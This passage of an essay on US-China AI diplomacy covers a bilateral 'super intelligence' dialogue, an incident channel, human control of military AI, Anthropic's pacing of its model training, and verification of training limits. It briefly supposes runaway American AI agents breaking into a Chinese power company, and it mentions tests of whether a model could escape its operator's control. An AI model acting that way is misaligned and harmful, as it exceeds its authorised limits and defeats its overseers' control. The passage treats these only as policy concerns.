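The two governments' announcements differed slightly. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The White House promised that the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council promised that it would take place in November. These differences are harmless, but both announcements omitted important details. Berkowitz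 (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what notice each side would have to give the other. Neither government announced any limit on training or any shared safety test.

*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

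If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government. An early call over the incident channel might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered such an attack would also call it an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence, such as logs of the agents' instructions.

A crisis hotline also needs somebody to answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His refusal supports the case that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make in *Before the first AI crisis* for talking regularly before a crisis comes. Officials who have already discussed what counts as an incident are more likely to answer a call during one.

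### Shenzhen and after

By November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Five days later the US tightened its chip controls, and on November 19 Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." Later in the interview he said this applied to any "major military operation," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is narrower, since it could leave out a small drone strike or a cyberattack. A human could also be "involved" just by approving a list of targets a machine had chosen.

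In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either version of the reported agreement between Trump and Xi would extend that understanding. But neither leader mentioned an AI agreement in the opening remarks reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi spoke about managing relations between the two countries, and Trump about trade, farmers and Iran. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

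The promise is believable partly because keeping it requires little sacrifice. Neither president wants a machine to start a war without him, so each would probably keep humans in charge whatever the other did. For the same reason, China can learn almost nothing from the promise about whether the United States would hold back in other ways. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

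The December 5 encryption warning was an early chance to use the new channel, since the weaknesses could affect Chinese banks as well as American ones. There's no public sign that Washington used the channel to tell Beijing more. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Anthropic has meanwhile made the largest sacrifice so far. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's sacrifice is more credible than a speech, especially if the outside evaluators confirm it. But it is stronger evidence of restraint by Anthropic than by the United States, whose other companies can use those six weeks to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier,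 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also welcomes the incident channel, while again urging Washington not to loosen export controls.

### Safety work in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a way to make progress without much trust. He thinks enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and wants each country to make its own AI safer to protect its own security, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel."

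The two governments would still talk. They could warn each other about new threats and share ways to test whether a model can design a pathogen or escape its operator's control. Researchers outside government could discuss less sensitive topics. Sheehan admits that a test for a dangerous ability can reveal how to build that ability. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. When the details were too risky, he would move to a more general discussion.

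Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to believe a Chinese counterpart who says Beijing takes a danger very seriously. But he thinks they could tell from a long technical conversation whether that person had thought hard about it. A government can understand a risk and still decide to take it, as he concedes, but one that doesn't understand the risk is unlikely to guard against it. He warns that without such conversations, each side will assume the other has given up safety altogether.

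This is a sensible place to start, and it fits the dialogue that the two governments have set up. But it does little about the reasons to hurry. A laboratory that learns a better test from its rival can still skip the test when it falls behind. Sheehan's approach works best if each government fears a catastrophe enough to be careful on its own. The moratorium model described earlier also has a middle range of danger in which each country would pause only if it trusted the other to pause. Parallel work might build some of that trust, but Sheehan says it might not be enough.

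### Limits that inspectors can check

Binding limits would directly address countries' reasons to hurry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research until superintelligence could be developed safely. People could keep using today's AI. Because the members wouldn't trust one another, the plan relies heavily on verification.

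AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the two countries could verify an AI slowdown by giving auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies. Skeptics often say that verification would require technology nobody has yet. In a Cold War precedent, American inspectors spent years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk checking what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

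Auditors inside companies would catch many violations, but they would miss a secret government laboratory, so inspectors would also have to track chips and large data centers. They wouldn't need to catch every violation immediately. If they could discover a forbidden training run within a month, a cheater would gain about a month's head start. A country might accept that risk, though it would be much less willing to accept a one-year head start.

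Auditors' access might be the hardest part to negotiate. An auditor who can see how a company trains its models can also learn its trade secrets, and neither government is likely to let the other's citizens inspect its best laboratories. Inspectors from third countries might be more acceptable, although they would need a lot of expertise.

Parallel work and binding limits can support each other. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. The two governments could develop inspection methods now and decide later whether to accept limits. This would speed up a later agreement and help each side judge whether the other was serious.

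### Would a rival exploit restraint?

Many Americans think a slowdown would only let China catch up. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Whether he's right depends largely on how much Chinese progress relies on American models.

Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and works at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If China works independently and doesn't slow down, it makes twelve months' worth and the lead disappears. If half of China's progress comes from learning from American models, that half slows too, so China makes about nine months' worth and the United States keeps a three-month lead. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement between the two sides, which is about how much of China's progress depends on American models.

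AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace its progress alone, because it holds that no other country can produce a frontier model. MiniMax's code-breaking results make that view harder to defend.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* relies instead on the American advantage in computing power, which it treats as the main influence on a model's quality. This is a good defense of safety tests, which use a small part of that power, but a weaker defense of a long slowdown, during which China could build more data centers.

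A leader can also limit its risk by slowing down in stages and continuing only if its rival slows down too. Jervis observed that a state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated. A country with a six-month lead, for example, can risk a month of it. But a step small enough to be safe may be too small to convince anyone under Kydd's test. Repeated steps could solve this, because a predatory state would become less willing to give up its advantage with each one.

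### Would a freeze reward the leader?

China's objection holds for an equal speed limit. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed, China would need a year to reach the point where the United States is today. The United States would therefore keep each new ability to itself for twice as long. Better inspections would reduce American fear of cheating but make China's problem worse, because they would prevent China from catching up by breaking the rules.

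A ceiling on AI capability would be fairer to the country behind. The leader would stop when it reached the ceiling, and the rival could keep working until it got there too. The United States would therefore lose its lead, so it would be hard to persuade the American government to accept a ceiling. But the Chinese government would find American agreement convincing for the same reason, since a predatory United States wouldn't give up its lead.

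A ceiling would be dangerous if it expired without a replacement, because two equally capable countries would start racing again, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader with a tiny lead takes very little care. The agreement would need to include a plan for what follows the ceiling, such as raising it only after both countries had passed the same tests.

If chip controls stayed in place, the United States could be far better prepared than China for the day the limit on training was raised. Washington could instead offer to license chips for Chinese data centers that admitted inspectors, and withdraw the licenses if the inspections stopped. Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety, because a government that treats safety as a concession will pursue it halfheartedly. That is a good reason not to trade chips for promises of better safety research, which takes real commitment. It applies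 less to a limit on training, because inspectors can check whether a country obeys the limit, however committed it is to safety.

### What a country could owe without having done wrong

People sometimes owe something for an act they had a right to do. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept its ship tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm. The waves damaged the dock by throwing the ship against it. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but made the ship's owner pay $500 because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

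The American AI program could similarly be justified by the diseases it might cure and the attacks it might stop, and still leave others to bear some of the damage. The comparison fits people in third countries best because, like the dock owner, they did nothing to cause the damage. It's weaker for a rival government, which chooses whether to hurry and may be benefiting from the race. Such a government isn't owed compensation for its own recklessness, or chips merely because it is behind.

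A leading country may still owe its rival measures whose drawbacks are small compared with the danger they reduce. It could share safety tests that reveal almost nothing about how to build a better model, report accidents that might look like attacks, and stop describing ordinary products as steps toward world dominance. It may also owe its rival a serious answer to any serious offer. For example, when Xi calls for keeping AI under human control, the US government could ask which tests and inspections he would accept, and it would lose nothing by asking even if he had none in mind.

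The encryption weaknesses show how such a duty might apply. The companies had good reasons to look for them and to keep the details from criminals. But a hospital in Brazil can't replace its vulnerable systems if nobody tells it which ones they are. Even if finding the weaknesses wasn't wrong, the United States could owe foreign governments, including China's, enough private warning to protect their hospitals before the methods spread.
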